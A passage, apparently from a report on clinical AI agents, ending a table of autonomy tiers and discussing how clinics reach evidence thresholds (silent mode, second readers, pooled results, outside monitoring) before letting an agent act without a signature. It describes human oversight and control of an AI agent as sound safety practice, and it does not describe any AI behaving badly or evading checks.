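| Carry out steps without a signature | A randomised comparison at several hospitals, while people still approve each step | Continuous checks by people outside the team that runs the agent |

The boundaries in this proposed scheme are open to argument. A small clinic could take years to collect three thousand chemotherapy charts. It could pool its results with other clinics that use the same version, or start with a weaker limit and keep a second reader until it had enough cases. But it would still have to run its own silent mode and couldn't rely on another hospital's results alone. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* cautions against assuming that evidence from one institution transfers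 unchanged to another, and a different laboratory connection or protocol could cause errors that the other hospital never saw.
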